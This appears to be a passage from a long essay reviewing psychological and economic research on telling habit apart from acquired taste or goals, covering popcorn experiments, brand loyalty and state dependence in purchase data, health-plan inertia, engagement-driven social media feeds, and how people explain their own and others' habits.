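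Other psychologists soon objected. Peter Bertocci (1940) asked why, if any means can become an end, people don't have a chaos of motives, one for every habit they have ever had. David McClelland (1942) argued that the supposedly independent motive might be an old response that was dying out slowly. Allport was open to this objection because he also used the term "functional autonomy" for simple repetition, such as rats continuing to scratch their ears after the irritation had stopped, which doesn't show that they had come to like scratching. He later distinguished such repetition from the interests and values that a person considers her own.

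The sailor is the most convincing of the three examples, because he longs for the sea when he is nowhere near it. A habit needs a cue, and people don't miss the habitual action when the cue is absent. The miser is harder to classify. He probably has a habit if he puts away every spare coin without thinking but doesn't mind when his wife spends the savings, whereas he cares about having the money if he lies awake worrying about it.

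An observer can also learn from what people do when they notice themselves acting. Suppose a friend joins the woman on her walk home and asks why they are going this way. If she laughs and turns back, she was following a habit. If she says she likes the trees and keeps walking, she may well have acquired a liking for the route, especially if she has nothing to gain by saying so. The observer could also see what she does if there is a barrier at the corner, which might end a habit but not a liking.

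People also seem to need different methods to resist habits and temptations. Wood, Mazar and Neal describe a diary study by Quinn and colleagues in which people tried to stop themselves from doing unwanted things. Some were habits, and others were temptations, which people expected to enjoy at the time and regret later. Watching themselves carefully helped people control habits but did little against temptations, apparently because it kept their attention on what they wanted. Distraction helped with temptations but not with habits, which could continue without attention. An acquired liking should respond to these methods as a temptation does, so if a man can stop snacking at night by paying attention to his hands, he probably wasn't snacking because he loved the food.

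None of these tests works well when someone does something out of habit and also enjoys it. Somebody who enjoys her evening run may still set off automatically, and on a rainy evening she may go only because of the habit.

De Houwer's alternative explanation of the popcorn study is that regulars may have acquired a liking for popcorn as part of a trip to the cinema, which feels incomplete without it. Wood, Mazar and Neal reply that people who valued the stale popcorn would have rated it more highly. This reply isn't very strong, because someone can dislike the taste of a food and still want the ritual, as many people do with Christmas pudding. The meeting room results don't settle the matter either, because people who wanted popcorn only as part of a cinema trip had no reason to eat it there.

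One detail of the second experiment even gives De Houwer some support. Participants chose between concrete descriptions of eating popcorn, such as chewing, and more abstract ones, such as being part of the movie experience. People with stronger habits chose more of the abstract descriptions. But participants made three such choices, and Neal and colleagues report only the total, so we don't know whether people with stronger habits chose the movie experience description more often.

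The change of hands is the best evidence against De Houwer's explanation. Those participants were still at the movies, so eating popcorn with the non-dominant hand should have completed the ritual just as well. Yet after the change, people with strong habits seemed to eat less popcorn when it was stale, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. De Houwer could also argue that the ritual justified a little effort, but not the nuisance of eating bad popcorn with the wrong hand. I expect a larger version of this experiment to favor habit, but the question is still open.

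### Whether every habit serves a goal

A professor walks toward the entrance he has used for years, although he knows it is closed for renovations. When he notices his mistake, he turns toward another door. The example comes from Kruglanski and Szumowska (2020), who claim that "all human actions are driven by specific goals", including habits. Wood, Mazar and Neal say this view implies that a leftover goal of using the old entrance overrode the professor's goal of using the new one. They think instead that the familiar walk across campus triggered the old response without any goal.

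Critics of the goal explanation mainly object that nobody could ever prove it wrong. However many goals a researcher rules out, someone can always propose another. De Houwer, who is more sympathetic to such explanations, admits that this is a danger.

They are right that there is always some goal. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is a mathematical version of this point, since a reward for doing whatever the person does will fit any behavior. But a claim about a particular goal can be wrong. Suppose someone suggests that the professor used the old entrance because it is closest to his office. Then he should be just as happy with another door that is equally close, and he should stop using the old one if his office moves. If he keeps heading for the old door anyway, the suggestion is wrong.

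Kruglanski and Szumowska could reply that the goal is unconscious. Wood, Mazar and Neal cite several attempts to test this. In one, frequent runners saw the names of places where they usually ran, too briefly to notice them. They then recognized words like "jogging" faster. Showing them their own reasons for running just as briefly had no such effect, although it did bring running to mind for occasional runners. We would expect this if places trigger running in habitual runners and goals don't. But the experiment measured what came to mind, not whether anyone went for a run.

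In another experiment, researchers trained hungry people to choose carrots when an abstract image appeared on a screen. Later, the participants could choose between carrots and M&Ms. Those with the most training chose carrots more often when the image appeared than when it didn't. The image had nothing to do with health or hunger, so it is hard to see why it would change what they wanted.

Someone who favors explanations based on goals might say that training had linked the image to a goal of eating healthily. That could be true, and researchers could test it by offering apples as well. Apples are about as healthy as carrots, so the image should make people more willing to take either one. If it only makes them more willing to take carrots, that would be evidence against the goal explanation. Someone could still say that their goal was to eat carrots in particular, but then the goal would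 just be another name for the habit.

The habit explanation can also be hard to refute. Its supporters can call an action a habit if a person keeps doing it after no longer wanting to, and if the person stops, they can say that the person overrode a habit that was still there. De Houwer and colleagues trained people to press keys for points, then told them that different keys would now earn the points. They changed keys without much difficulty, which seemed to show that they had been pursuing points all along.

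Wood, Mazar and Neal tested for a habit, which is better than simply asserting that one was there. They predicted that people would be slower on the items designed to produce a habit if they were overriding one. In the reanalyzed reaction times, people were about a fifth of a second slower on these items at first, and the difference had almost disappeared after 36 trials. However, the participants had practiced all the items extensively, so the slower items may just have been harder. A comparison with people who had practiced less would help to settle whether habit or difficulty slowed them down.

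Both sides could therefore do more to say in advance what would change their minds. Someone who thinks a habit serves a goal should name the goal, and give up that explanation if people won't accept another way of achieving it. Someone who thinks there is no goal should predict when the action will continue and when it will stop. If well-practiced people respond to a change in what they want as quickly and easily as beginners do, even when the old cue is present and they have no time to think, the habit explanation has failed for that action.

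For an observer who wants to help, part of this dispute is about how to use the word "goal". Suppose Kruglanski and Szumowska are right, and the professor briefly had a goal of using the old entrance. A robot that inferred this goal and helped him achieve it would take him to a locked door. He wants to get into the building, as he shows when he notices where he is going and turns around.

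## Separating habit from taste in purchase records and platform data

Suppose a supermarket's records show that a woman has bought the same brand of margarine 40 weeks in a row. The supermarket can't test whether this is habit by feeding her margarine until she no longer wants it, and nobody asked what she was thinking when she bought it. But shopping records cover thousands of people over years, during which prices change and people move to other cities. Economists use these changes to work out why people repeat their choices.

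### Why last year's choice predicts this year's

*Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) studied why married women who had worked in the past were more likely to be working now. One possible explanation is state dependence, in which a past choice affects the present one. For example, working may teach a woman skills that raise her wage, which changes her later choices. Alternatively, some women may always have been more likely to work, for reasons missing from the data. Their past work then predicts their present work without affecting it.

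Heckman illustrates this with urns. Each year a woman draws a ball from her own urn, works if it is red, and puts it back. If some urns contain more red balls than others, a woman who drew red last year is more likely to draw red again, but only because her urn is probably one of those with more red balls. Now suppose all the urns start out the same, but a woman who draws red adds more red balls to her urn. Then an early red draw itself makes her more likely to work in later years.

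In another version, someone replaces a few balls in each urn at random every year, regardless of what the woman draws. Recent draws then predict the next one better than old draws do, although no draw affects any other. The same can happen when a shopper goes through a phase of liking one brand, and her purchase records can look a lot like state dependence.

An analyst therefore needs each person's history and has to account for differences in people's underlying tendencies. Otherwise, the analyst may mistake some women's steady tendency to work for an effect of having worked before. This error can also lead the analyst to underestimate other causes. Women with several children now tend to have worked less in the past, so an analyst who exaggerates the effect of past work will underestimate how much children keep women from working.

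Heckman found that past employment affected the present choices of women beyond childbearing age, even after he controlled for many kinds of differences between them. The effect seemed weak for younger women. Methods that control poorly for these differences "dramatically overstate" the effect of past employment.

### A choice between two brands

Economists usually model such choices with the same exponential rule as inverse planning. For two brands at the same price, it gives:

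log-odds of choosing A = taste + γ × last choice

Taste is positive if the shopper prefers A and negative if she prefers B. The last choice is 1 if she bought A last time and −1 if she bought B. The number γ measures how strongly her last choice affects this one.

If half of all shoppers have a taste of 2, the other half have a taste of −2, and γ is zero, each shopper buys her favorite brand 88% of the time, whatever she bought last week. Of the shoppers who bought A last week, 79% buy it again, because most of them prefer A. An analyst who assumes that everyone has the same taste will conclude that nobody prefers either brand and that γ is about 1.3, even though the last purchase has no effect.

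In another town, nobody prefers either brand and γ really is about 1.3. Shoppers here also repeat their last purchase 79% of the time. Over five trips, 39% of them buy the same brand every time, compared with 6% if they chose at random. An analyst whose model leaves out the last choice can explain this only by strong tastes. He mistakes habit for taste, as did the observer who inferred a liking for a street from five walks down it.

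A one-week sale on B would let him tell the two towns apart. Suppose a regular buyer of A switches to B for the sale. In the first town, she goes back to A the following week with probability 0.88, because she still prefers it. In the second, the probability is only 0.21, because B is now the brand she bought last.

### Margarine and orange juice

Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010), in *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, looked for this effect in household purchases of margarine and refrigerated orange juice. They allowed tastes to vary between households in very flexible ways, and still found that households tended to buy what they had bought before.

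To check whether taste explained the apparent state dependence, the researchers shuffled the order of each household's purchases and estimated the model again. A stable taste affects how often a household buys a brand but not the order of its purchases, so an effect caused by taste should have survived the shuffling. The effect disappeared.

They also considered whether households repeated purchases because they were going through phases of liking a brand. A household that buys a brand because it is on sale is less likely to be in such a phase, so if phases explained the repetition, sale purchases should lead to fewer repeats. They concluded that phases did not explain it.

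A shopper might also stay with a brand because comparing prices takes effort. If so, she should be less likely to buy it again when a prominent display makes another brand's price easy to see. Or she might not know whether she would like the other brands, in which case her tendency to stay should fade as she tries them. Dubé and colleagues found that their data fitted neither explanation but did fit what they call loyalty, in which buying or consuming a brand changes the household's preferences.

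A shopper's loyalty to a brand of margarine is still ambiguous evidence of what she wants. She may have acquired a liking for its taste, or she may pick up the same tub out of habit, and her purchase record would look the same either way. If the manufacturer changed the recipe for the worse, a shopper who likes the taste should stop buying the margarine soon after trying the new version, while a habitual one might continue for months. The supermarket could also rearrange its shelves, which would remove one of the cues for the habit without changing the taste.

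The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Shopping records usually begin long after people have started shopping, so the analyst doesn't know what each household bought just before the first recorded trip. The analyst can't treat the earliest recorded brand as random, because the household probably chose it partly from taste. Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2019) show in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction* that popular shortcuts for this problem can make the estimate of state dependence wrong by a factor of 2 to 2.5, even when the records are fairly long. They recommend estimating the missing starting brand along with the rest of the model.

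### Shoppers who move to another state

A brand can be popular in one part of the United States and rare in another. *The Evolution of Brand Preferences* (Bronnenberg, Dube and Gentzkow, 2012) combined purchase records with data on where shoppers had previously lived. After a move, people face the same shelves, prices and advertising as their new neighbors, so any remaining difference in what they buy should come from their past.

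Suppose a brand has 60% of the market where a woman grew up and 20% where she lives now. On average, movers closed about 60% of the gap between the two shares right away, which would bring her to 36%. The rest took more than 20 years to halve, so after two decades she would still buy the brand about 28% of the time. Bronnenberg and colleagues estimate that brand preferences formed in this way explain 40% of the geographic variation in market shares.

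These people probably weren't acting mainly from habit. Moving takes away the old store and the route through it, which should weaken a habit, as it seems to have done for the students who changed universities. A preference that lasts 20 years in new stores looks more like an acquired liking. But the familiar label could still be a cue, and some movers may never have tried the local brand.

### Keeping a health plan that has become a bad deal

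*Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets* (Handel, 2013) studies a large American firm that replaced its health plans and made every employee choose a new one. In later years, employees who did nothing kept their plan, even though premiums had changed considerably.

New employees had no existing plan to keep, so their choices show what people picked when they had to decide at the new prices. In *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (LSE, 2014), a summary of his findings, Handel compares two groups of about 1,500 people. One group joined the firm the year the premium for comprehensive insurance rose, and the other had joined a year earlier. The groups were almost identical demographically, but the newest employees were much less likely to choose comprehensive insurance, while many of those who had joined a year earlier kept it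 as their default.

For some employees, the old plan had become worse than another one however much care they needed, and the better plan covered the same doctors. Neither caution nor an expectation of falling ill could make the old plan a sensible choice for them. Yet only about 11% of these employees switched in the first year, and 25% had switched after two years.

Handel also modeled employees' choices as depending on their health risk, risk aversion and inertia. He estimated that inertia cost employees an average of $2,032 a year. An observer who attributed their choices to preference alone would have wrongly inferred that they strongly wanted comprehensive insurance.

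But this inertia isn't a habit. People choose a health plan once a year, and these employees kept theirs by doing nothing, so they had no practiced action for a cue to trigger. Some may never have opened the letter about the new premiums. Others may have read it and decided that comparing plans would take a whole afternoon. A reminder would help the first group and a simpler form would help the second, but neither would necessarily help the woman who keeps walking past a closed bakery.

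### Putting the past into the utility function

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, treat persistence as part of a person's preferences. In their model, a person's satisfaction depends on what she consumes now and on a stock built up by past consumption. For a smoker, each cigarette adds to this stock, which fades over time. A person is potentially addicted to something if consuming more of it now leads her to consume more later. By this definition, people can be addicted to jogging, religion and music as well as heroin.

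The smoker in this model looks ahead. A larger stock makes the next cigarette more attractive, but she also knows that smoking it will harm her later, and that the harm grows with the stock. Her smoking feeds on itself only if the attraction grows faster than the expected cost. Becker and Murphy write this condition as:

(σ + 2δ) × α_cS > −α_SS

Here σ is how heavily she discounts the future and δ is how quickly the effects of past smoking fade. The term α_cS is how much the stock raises the value of smoking a little more, and −α_SS reflects how quickly the effects of a growing stock get worse. People who discount the future heavily are therefore more prone to harmful addictions, because they give less weight to the later harm.

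In the model, a small event can also start or end an addiction. Suppose a woman's stock shrinks by a fifth each day, and her daily smoking is 0.3 cigarettes per unit of stock, minus two. With a stock of 20 she smokes four cigarettes, which exactly replace the four units she loses. If a stressful week raises her stock to 21, she smokes 4.3 and loses only 4.2, so the stock keeps growing. At 19 she smokes 3.7 and loses 3.8, so the stock shrinks and she eventually stops smoking. Becker and Murphy use unstable points like this to explain why people give up strong addictions abruptly.

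Applied to the walk home, the theory would give the woman a stock of past walks that makes each new walk more enjoyable. This describes an acquired liking well. But if she turns at the corner from habit and gets nothing from the street, the theory would be wrong about her even if the model fitted her route perfectly.

Becker and Murphy's theory makes predictions that could count against it. It predicts that a smoker should respond more to a permanent rise in cigarette prices than to a temporary one, because she considers what smoking today will cost her in later years. Someone who lights up automatically after coffee wouldn't consider next year's price. If smokers cut down before an expected price rise, they are at least partly planning ahead, although they might still light some cigarettes out of habit.

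### What the shopper loses

Anyone who wants to help a shopper needs to know why she keeps buying the same brand. Suppose she pays 40 cents more each week for her usual margarine than for one she would enjoy just as much if she had no history with either, which adds up to $20 over 50 weeks. If years of buying it have given her a liking worth at least 40 cents a tub, she loses nothing by staying, and an app that switched her to the cheaper brand would harm her. If she buys it out of habit, the app would save her $20. If she stays because comparing prices is a nuisance, whether the switch would help depends on how much she dislikes comparing them.

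Governments also need to separate habit from taste when they use estimated preferences to judge a policy. Rawat and Rust describe a model by Gillingham and colleagues, who used Danish drivers' car purchases and trades under a very high tax on new cars to infer their preferences. The model implied that most Danes would be better off with a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on fuel. If some drivers keep their old cars out of inertia and the model treats this as a preference for old cars, its estimate of their gains will be wrong.

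Correcting people's inertia can also lower overall welfare, even if their preferences have been inferred correctly. Handel calculated that if employees had less inertia, they would make better choices at given premiums. But those with low medical costs would leave the comprehensive plan, which would raise its premium for the people who remained, and welfare would fall overall.

### Impulse on platforms that learn from clicks

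A social media platform can change what someone sees after every click, much faster than a supermarket, which changes its shelves every few months. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) examines what happens when a platform's operators want to please its users but can observe only their engagement, such as how long they stay.

In one model of platform use, a user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. If a post appeals to her impulsive side, she keeps scrolling whether or not she thinks it is worth her time. If it doesn't, her reflective side decides whether to continue or do something else. She may therefore stay for an hour because the posts are valuable to her, or because they keep appealing to her impulsive side.

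Suppose she wants to stop at the first opportunity, and each post has a 50% chance of catching her impulsive side. She will see two posts on average, or ten if the chance rises to 90%. A platform that measures success by engagement will conclude that the second feed is five times as good, although she wanted to leave both as soon as she could. If the feed becomes too hard to leave, she may decide on reflection not to open it at all, and the platform will lose her with no earlier sign of trouble in its engagement figures.

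Habit differs from impulse. Someone acting on impulse wants the next video at that moment, even if she regrets watching it later, whereas someone acting from habit may open the app at the bus stop every morning without wanting anything in it. If the platform filled her feed with dull posts, she would soon stop scrolling but might keep opening the app for weeks. The model by Kleinberg and colleagues explains why she stays on the app better than it explains why she opens it, because in the model her reflective side decides whether to start.

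In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) looked for habit formation and self-control problems in an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. They paid some participants to spend less time on social media, YouTube and web browsers for three weeks, and these participants cut their use by 56 minutes a day. After the payments stopped, they used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the comparison group for the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less for the three weeks after that.

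Like the sale on brand B, the payments temporarily changed what people did without depending on what each person liked, so the difference that remained is good evidence of state dependence. Allcott and colleagues call this habit formation, but they use the term much as Becker and Murphy would, for any effect of past use on present demand. Participants may have lost an automatic response to the sight of their phones. They may also have come to like the apps less, or discovered in those three weeks that they preferred reading.

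Another part of the experiment let people set daily limits on their own future use, and this reduced use by 22 minutes a day. People who were happy with their future choices would not need to restrict them, so this suggests a problem with self-control. The researchers estimated that such problems account for 31% of social media use. They also found signs that people pay little attention to how today's use affects tomorrow's, which counts against Becker and Murphy's model, in which addicts are far-sighted.

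A person's limit on her app use doesn't show whether she was fighting an impulse or a habit. It could stop her from watching one more video she wants to see, or remind her that she has opened the app again without meaning to. The same half hour of use can therefore involve both self-control problems and habits.

### Sharing news without considering it

Ceylan, Anderson and Wood (2023), in *Sharing of Misinformation Is Habitual, Not Just Lazy or Biased*, came closer to testing habit itself. They showed people true and false news headlines and asked which they would share. People with weak sharing habits shared 15% of the true headlines and 6% of the false ones, while those with strong habits shared 43% and 38%.

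Strongly habitual users also shared headlines that conflicted with their own politics. An observer who sees such a user share a false story therefore has less reason to conclude that she wanted to help her political side, though she may still have believed the story. Ceylan and colleagues think that likes and comments first teach people to share, and that the platform's layout later prompts them to share without considering the result.

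Like the stale popcorn experiment, this one tests whether people with strong habits respond less to the quality of what is in front of them. It has a similar weakness, because the frequent sharers may have had a goal that accuracy doesn't affect. Someone who mainly wants attention has good reason to share a surprising headline regardless of whether it is true or which party it embarrasses.

In another experiment, the researchers rewarded some participants for sharing accurate information, who continued to share more accurately after the rewards stopped. They may have formed a habit of sharing accurately, but they may also have learned from the rewards that the researchers wanted accuracy. Making accuracy irrelevant or undesirable before the final test would have helped to separate these explanations.

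### When users say they want something else

Platforms could ask people what they want as well as watch what they do. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli et al., 2025) compared posts chosen by Twitter's ranking algorithm with the most recent posts from accounts that users followed. At the time of the study, in 2023, the algorithm relied heavily on predicted engagement. Users rated posts from both feeds, so they did not have to recall what they usually liked.

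The algorithm showed people more angry posts and more posts hostile to their political opponents. Users said these posts made them feel worse about the other side, and they didn't prefer the political posts the algorithm selected. Across all subjects, though, they slightly preferred its choices to the most recent posts. So engagement partly reflected what people wanted, but it was a poor guide on politics, where people can reply to an infuriating post they would rather not have seen.

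When the researchers instead ranked posts by what users said they wanted, the feed contained less anger and hostility. It may also have shown people more posts that agreed with their views. Some users may be happy with this, but a platform that wants to expose them to other opinions would have to decide whether to overrule them.

Ratings like these can help a platform discount impulsive clicks, because people can judge a post after it has caught their attention. They reveal less about habit. A woman who opens the app at every bus stop may honestly rate the posts as interesting, even though she didn't want to read anything when she took out her phone. To learn whether she opens the app out of habit, the platform would have to ask her why she opened it, or check whether she still opens it at bus stops after moving the icon to another screen.

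## How people explain their own and others' habits

When people act out of habit, they often overlook it and explain the action by a mood or feeling instead, so asking a user why she opened an app may not reveal the real reason. They make a similar mistake when explaining other people's actions, although they reason about habits quite well once someone brings up the idea.

### Coffee, tiredness and a practiced key

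*Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits* (Mazar and Wood, 2022) reports a study of coffee drinking among 112 American college students. According to USC Dornsife's *Wake up and smell the habit*, a summary from the researchers' university, participants said tiredness was about twice as important as habit in getting them to drink coffee. The researchers then tracked their coffee drinking and tiredness every two hours for a week. Habit influenced how much coffee they drank as strongly as tiredness did.

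However, the diary may underestimate how often people drink coffee because of tiredness. Someone who feels wide awake at eight may drink coffee then so that she won't be tired at ten. Her diary would show coffee without tiredness, which looks like habit.

An experiment on helping among 809 adults avoids this problem. Participants first recalled a positive, negative or neutral memory, and then repeatedly pressed a left-hand or right-hand key. Next, the researchers asked them to help by completing extra trials, with one key for yes and the other for no. People who had practiced the "no" key more than the "yes" key refused more often than people who had practiced both equally. Participants tended to attribute their answer to their mood, but the practice influenced it far more.

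This experiment is better evidence than the diary because the researchers controlled which key people practiced, so unhelpful people couldn't have chosen to practice the "no" key. Yet anyone watching would have assumed that a person who refused didn't want to help, and the people who refused could easily conclude the same about themselves.

Mazar and Wood also gave participants an incentive to explain behavior accurately, but the participants still attributed habits to inner states. So they weren't just giving the first answer that came to mind, or one that made them sound thoughtful. They made the same error when explaining someone else's behavior.

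Mazar and Wood's results suggest that an observer probably won't see a habit that the person acting from it has missed. Other findings gave reasons to expect people to be better at recognizing habits. People are usually readier to blame their surroundings for their own behavior than for other people's, and since surroundings trigger habits, they might have noticed their own. *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* cites evidence that people recognize the causes of others' behavior more accurately than the causes of their own, so observers might have noticed habits that the people acting from them had missed.

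Some psychologists would say that participants who gave a goal as their reason weren't necessarily wrong. In *Reasons to Remain Critical About the Literature on Habits*, a reply to the review by Wood, Mazar and Neal, researchers whose data the review had reanalyzed argue that it dismissed goal-directed explanations of habitual behavior too easily, and that a finer analysis of their data supports them. If they are right, people in the helping experiment might have pressed the practiced key because their goal was to answer quickly, though mood still wouldn't be the right explanation.

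Misreading a habit also makes it harder to change. A student who thinks she drinks coffee because she is tired may try going to bed earlier, when it would help more to stop walking past the café.

It also makes her answers less useful to an observer. If a friend asks the woman on the longer street why she goes that way, she may sincerely say that she likes the trees, because that is the best reason she can think of. The observer would get better evidence from seeing whether she still goes that way after the city cuts down the trees.

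### Whether a commuter takes the shortcut

Mazar and Wood's participants explained something that had already happened, while people in the route experiments by Gershman and colleagues predicted what someone would do next. In the first experiment, 264 people saw a map of a commuter's two possible routes home, predicted which one he would take, and then saw him take the shorter one. After either two or eight such trips, an even shorter route opened up.

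If people expect repetition to create a habit, they should be less confident that someone will take a shortcut after eight trips than after two. The share of participants who predicted the shortcut fell only slightly, from 94% after two trips to 86% after eight.

People probably expected more planning than actually occurs. Gershman and colleagues cite a study of virtual mazes in which, after nine repetitions, most participants missed half of the shortcuts that later became available. The comparison is rough because navigating a maze on a screen differs from walking home.

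The researchers then told participants that the commuter had kept to his old route, and asked them to explain why. Of those who had seen two trips, 43% used a word or phrase such as "habit", "routine" or "autopilot", compared with 57% of those who had seen eight. These figures may be somewhat too high, because the researchers also counted "always" and "familiar", which people might use to describe a preference.

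Still, many people who hadn't predicted a habit mentioned one when they had to explain a surprising choice. The man watching the woman walk home also has to explain a choice after the fact, so he might think of habit too. But he has only ever seen her take the longer street, whereas the participants had already seen the commuter choose the shorter of two routes several times, which gave them reason to think he cared about distance.

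The small effect of repetition in this experiment is also hard to interpret. Participants may have inferred that he preferred the old route or was attached to it, but they may also have expected him to take it again simply because they had predicted and watched the same trip so many times. The researchers therefore ran two more experiments in which people read about the trips instead of watching them.

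In one study, 51 people read about Bob, who commutes home by the same route every day. The instructions said that he might miss a new shortcut if he had formed a habit, and that the strength of the habit might depend on how often he had taken his usual route. Participants then estimated how likely he was to take the shortcut after various numbers of days, from 5 to 100. The more days he had commuted, the more likely they thought he was to miss it (average correlation 0.57). But after 20 days they still thought he would probably take the shortcut, and their estimates leveled off at about an even chance.

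In the other experiment, 33 people answered the same questions without mention of habit. The average correlation was 0.06, which could easily be due to chance and was significantly lower than in the first group. People evidently know that repetition makes habits, but they didn't apply this to Bob unless reminded.

The first group's instructions were more than a reminder, though, because they practically stated that the number of days mattered. With only 33 people, the second experiment could also have missed a weak effect. Gershman and colleagues concluded that they had no strong evidence that people spontaneously think of habit when predicting a route.

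### Turning a door knob the wrong way

In another set of experiments, people were much more inclined to expect a habit. In the story used, a man has just started a new job, and someone warns him that his office door will get stuck if he turns the knob counterclockwise. The knobs in his home turn clockwise in one version of the story and counterclockwise in the other. Participants predicted which way he would turn the office knob, on a scale from 0 (definitely counterclockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise).

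The average prediction was 83 if his knobs at home turned clockwise and 41 if they turned counterclockwise. In the second case, people thought it slightly more likely than not that he would turn the knob the wrong way, despite the warning.

Predictions for the man with counterclockwise knobs at home also depended on whether he was in a hurry. The average prediction was 33 when he was late for a meeting and turned the knob at once, and 64 when he arrived early and hesitated first. For the man with clockwise knobs at home, it was about 85 in both cases, because his habit and his plan would lead him to do the same thing.

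In a further experiment, participants thought he was more likely to make the mistake if he was thinking hard about a meeting with his boss than if his mind was clear. The distraction made the most difference to their predictions when he had the wrong habit. These predictions agree with research showing that people act on habit more when they have little time or attention.

Some participants learned that a man had turned a knob counterclockwise, which was the wrong way, and trapped a co-worker in the office for the day. They chose among three explanations: he was used to turning knobs that way, it was an accident, or he wanted to trap his co-worker. When the knobs in his home turned counterclockwise, 32 of 41 people chose habit. When his home knobs turned clockwise, 27 people chose accident and nine chose habit, although he couldn't have learned that habit at home.

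People also blamed him less when he had the wrong habit, giving an average rating of 48 out of 100 instead of 69. Gershman and colleagues suggest that people may see a mistake caused by habit as harder to prevent than an ordinary accident, or that they may be more forgiving of habits because habits usually do some good. Being preoccupied also reduced the blame, but being in a hurry didn't.

It isn't clear why people expected habit at the door but not on the way home. Gershman and colleagues propose that people may have stronger beliefs about habits in routine actions like turning knobs, whereas finding a route seems to require planning. People may also think that a habit can control a brief movement more easily than a whole journey. Or the story about the knobs may have drawn attention to habit.

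The last explanation deserves a lot of weight. Participants learned almost nothing about the man's home except which way its knobs turned, and each of them read both versions, so most would realize that this detail was supposed to matter. Gershman and colleagues count these experiments as evidence that people think of habit without prompting, but the story prompted them fairly strongly.

The stories also differ in how easy it is to find a goal behind the action. Few people would believe that the man wanted to trap his co-worker on his first day, but it is easy to believe that Bob likes his usual route. If people think of habit mainly when they can't find a plausible goal, they will recognize it in the door knob story but often miss it in the story of the woman on the longer street, because almost anyone can imagine liking a street. Researchers could test this by telling participants that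 Bob hates the noise on his old route and seeing whether they expect a habit more often.

Gershman and colleagues think people may attribute actions to habit less often than they should, though the researchers didn't measure how often commuters act from habit. They suggest this might happen because people notice themselves planning, which usually takes conscious attention, but often don't notice themselves acting from habit. Someone who judges others by her own experience would then overestimate how much they plan.

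### When other people seem to follow a script

People notice when others act automatically if they are asked to look for it. In *The Detection of Automatic Behavior in Other People*, Ullman and Bass (2024) surveyed 2,962 Americans about their interactions over the past week. After explaining that people sometimes go through the motions and sometimes think about what they are doing, they asked respondents in what percentage of the interactions the other person had seemed to act automatically.

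The average was about 45%, but most answers clustered around 30% or 70%. At least a third of participants' examples came from customer service, such as a shop owner greeting every customer with the same words. Others came from home, such as a husband making agreeable noises while looking at his phone.

These figures depend on memory, and people probably forgot many of their dullest exchanges. Ullman and Bass therefore ran a second study, in which they showed 1,566 people short clips from 90 YouTube videos, including advertisements, cooking videos, news, acting and video diaries. One group of 309 rated how automatic each speaker seemed, and the other groups rated how informative, engaging, convincing or likable the speaker was.

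To measure agreement, the researchers repeatedly split the viewers into two random halves and correlated the average ratings each half gave the videos. For automaticity, the correlation was 0.94. Viewers took under six seconds after a clip to rate automaticity, about as long as they took to rate the other qualities. Speakers who seemed more automatic also seemed somewhat more informative, but no more or less likable, engaging or convincing.

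The correlation of 0.94 is between the average ratings of two halves of the viewers, so one observer watching one woman can't rely on the same level of agreement. Each viewer saw 30 of the 90 videos, so about 103 people rated each video for automaticity, and about 50 of them contributed to each half's average. Averaging removes most of the differences between individuals. By the standard formula for the reliability of averages, the ratings of two individual viewers would correlate at only about 0.23.

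Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the viewers were right, because they could all be relying on the same misleading cue. In related work, Ullman, Bass and colleagues identified repetition, attention and a lack of verbal stumbles as possible signs that someone is acting automatically. But a trained actor can practice his "ums" until everyone thinks he is improvising, and a careful speaker who never stumbles may look automatic to everyone while choosing each word. Ullman and Bass warn that their ratings don't show whether the people were acting automatically.

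Viewers could all agree about who is acting from habit and still be wrong, so researchers would need an independent measure of habit in the people they film to test viewers' accuracy. For example, they could film regular moviegoers eating fresh popcorn, ask viewers to pick out those who would keep eating if it were stale, and compare these picks with how much stale popcorn each person eats in a later test.

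An action can also seem automatic without being done out of habit. A barista who asks every customer about milk may barely think about the words, but she would presumably stop asking if the café ran out of milk, so her question still serves a goal. When a reviewer raised a similar point, Ullman and Bass replied that customers don't usually think about the barista's goals at all, and that it is simpler to assume there are none. That is reasonable as an account of what customers think, but it doesn't show whether the barista has a goal.

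The survey seems to conflict with Mazar and Wood's finding that people overlook habits. Ullman and Bass suggest that asking "Why did you do that?" encourages people to answer with beliefs and desires, and that they might mention habit more often if it were one of the options. The door-knob experiment supports this, since most people chose habit from a list when it fitted the man's history. The coffee study counts against it, because participants considered habit and still rated tiredness about twice as important.

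The two findings may also concern different situations. People in the survey mostly described conversations in which the other person was obviously uninterested, whereas an observer at the corner cannot hear whether the woman is bored with her route.

Ullman and Bass suspect that when people decide someone is following a script, they stop reasoning about that person's beliefs and goals. An observer who did this would avoid wrongly inferring that the woman likes the longer street, but he would also ignore the evidence that the street once had something worth the extra walk to her.

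### Treating a habit as if it had been chosen

In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2020) argues that rationalization, or inventing a reason for something one did without a reason, can be useful. The person comes up with beliefs and desires that would have made the action sensible, and then often adopts them.

People seem to change their minds in this way. In one experiment that Cushman describes, researchers tricked people into believing that they had unconsciously chosen between two vacation destinations, such as Greece and Thailand. People then began to prefer the destination they thought they had chosen.

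Rationalization looks like a mistake. Cushman gives the example of someone who wants cookies and believes they are in the kitchen, but walks into the living room. If she concludes that she never wanted cookies, or that they must be in the living room, she adds a second error to the first. Cushman agrees that rationalization would be harmful if people acted only for good reasons or by mistake.

But people also act from habit, instinct and social norms. An infant who crawls to the edge of a drop pulls back by instinct, without believing that heights are dangerous. If the infant then concludes that it pulled back because heights are dangerous, it is wrong about why it acted but has learned a true fact about heights. Cushman calls this a "useful fiction". The fiction is that the infant had a reason, and it is useful because natural selection shaped the instinct in a world where drops are dangerous.

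A habit can carry information in the same way. Suppose a man always sits at the back of his usual bus because he had several cold rides near the front door, though he has since forgotten them. If he notices where he sits and concludes that the front is uncomfortable, he can use this on another bus or tell a friend. The habit alone wouldn't help him do either, because only his usual bus triggers it. Cushman argues more broadly that rationalization puts what people have learned into a form they can use for planning. He compares this to inverse planning, since they work backward from their own action to a reason.

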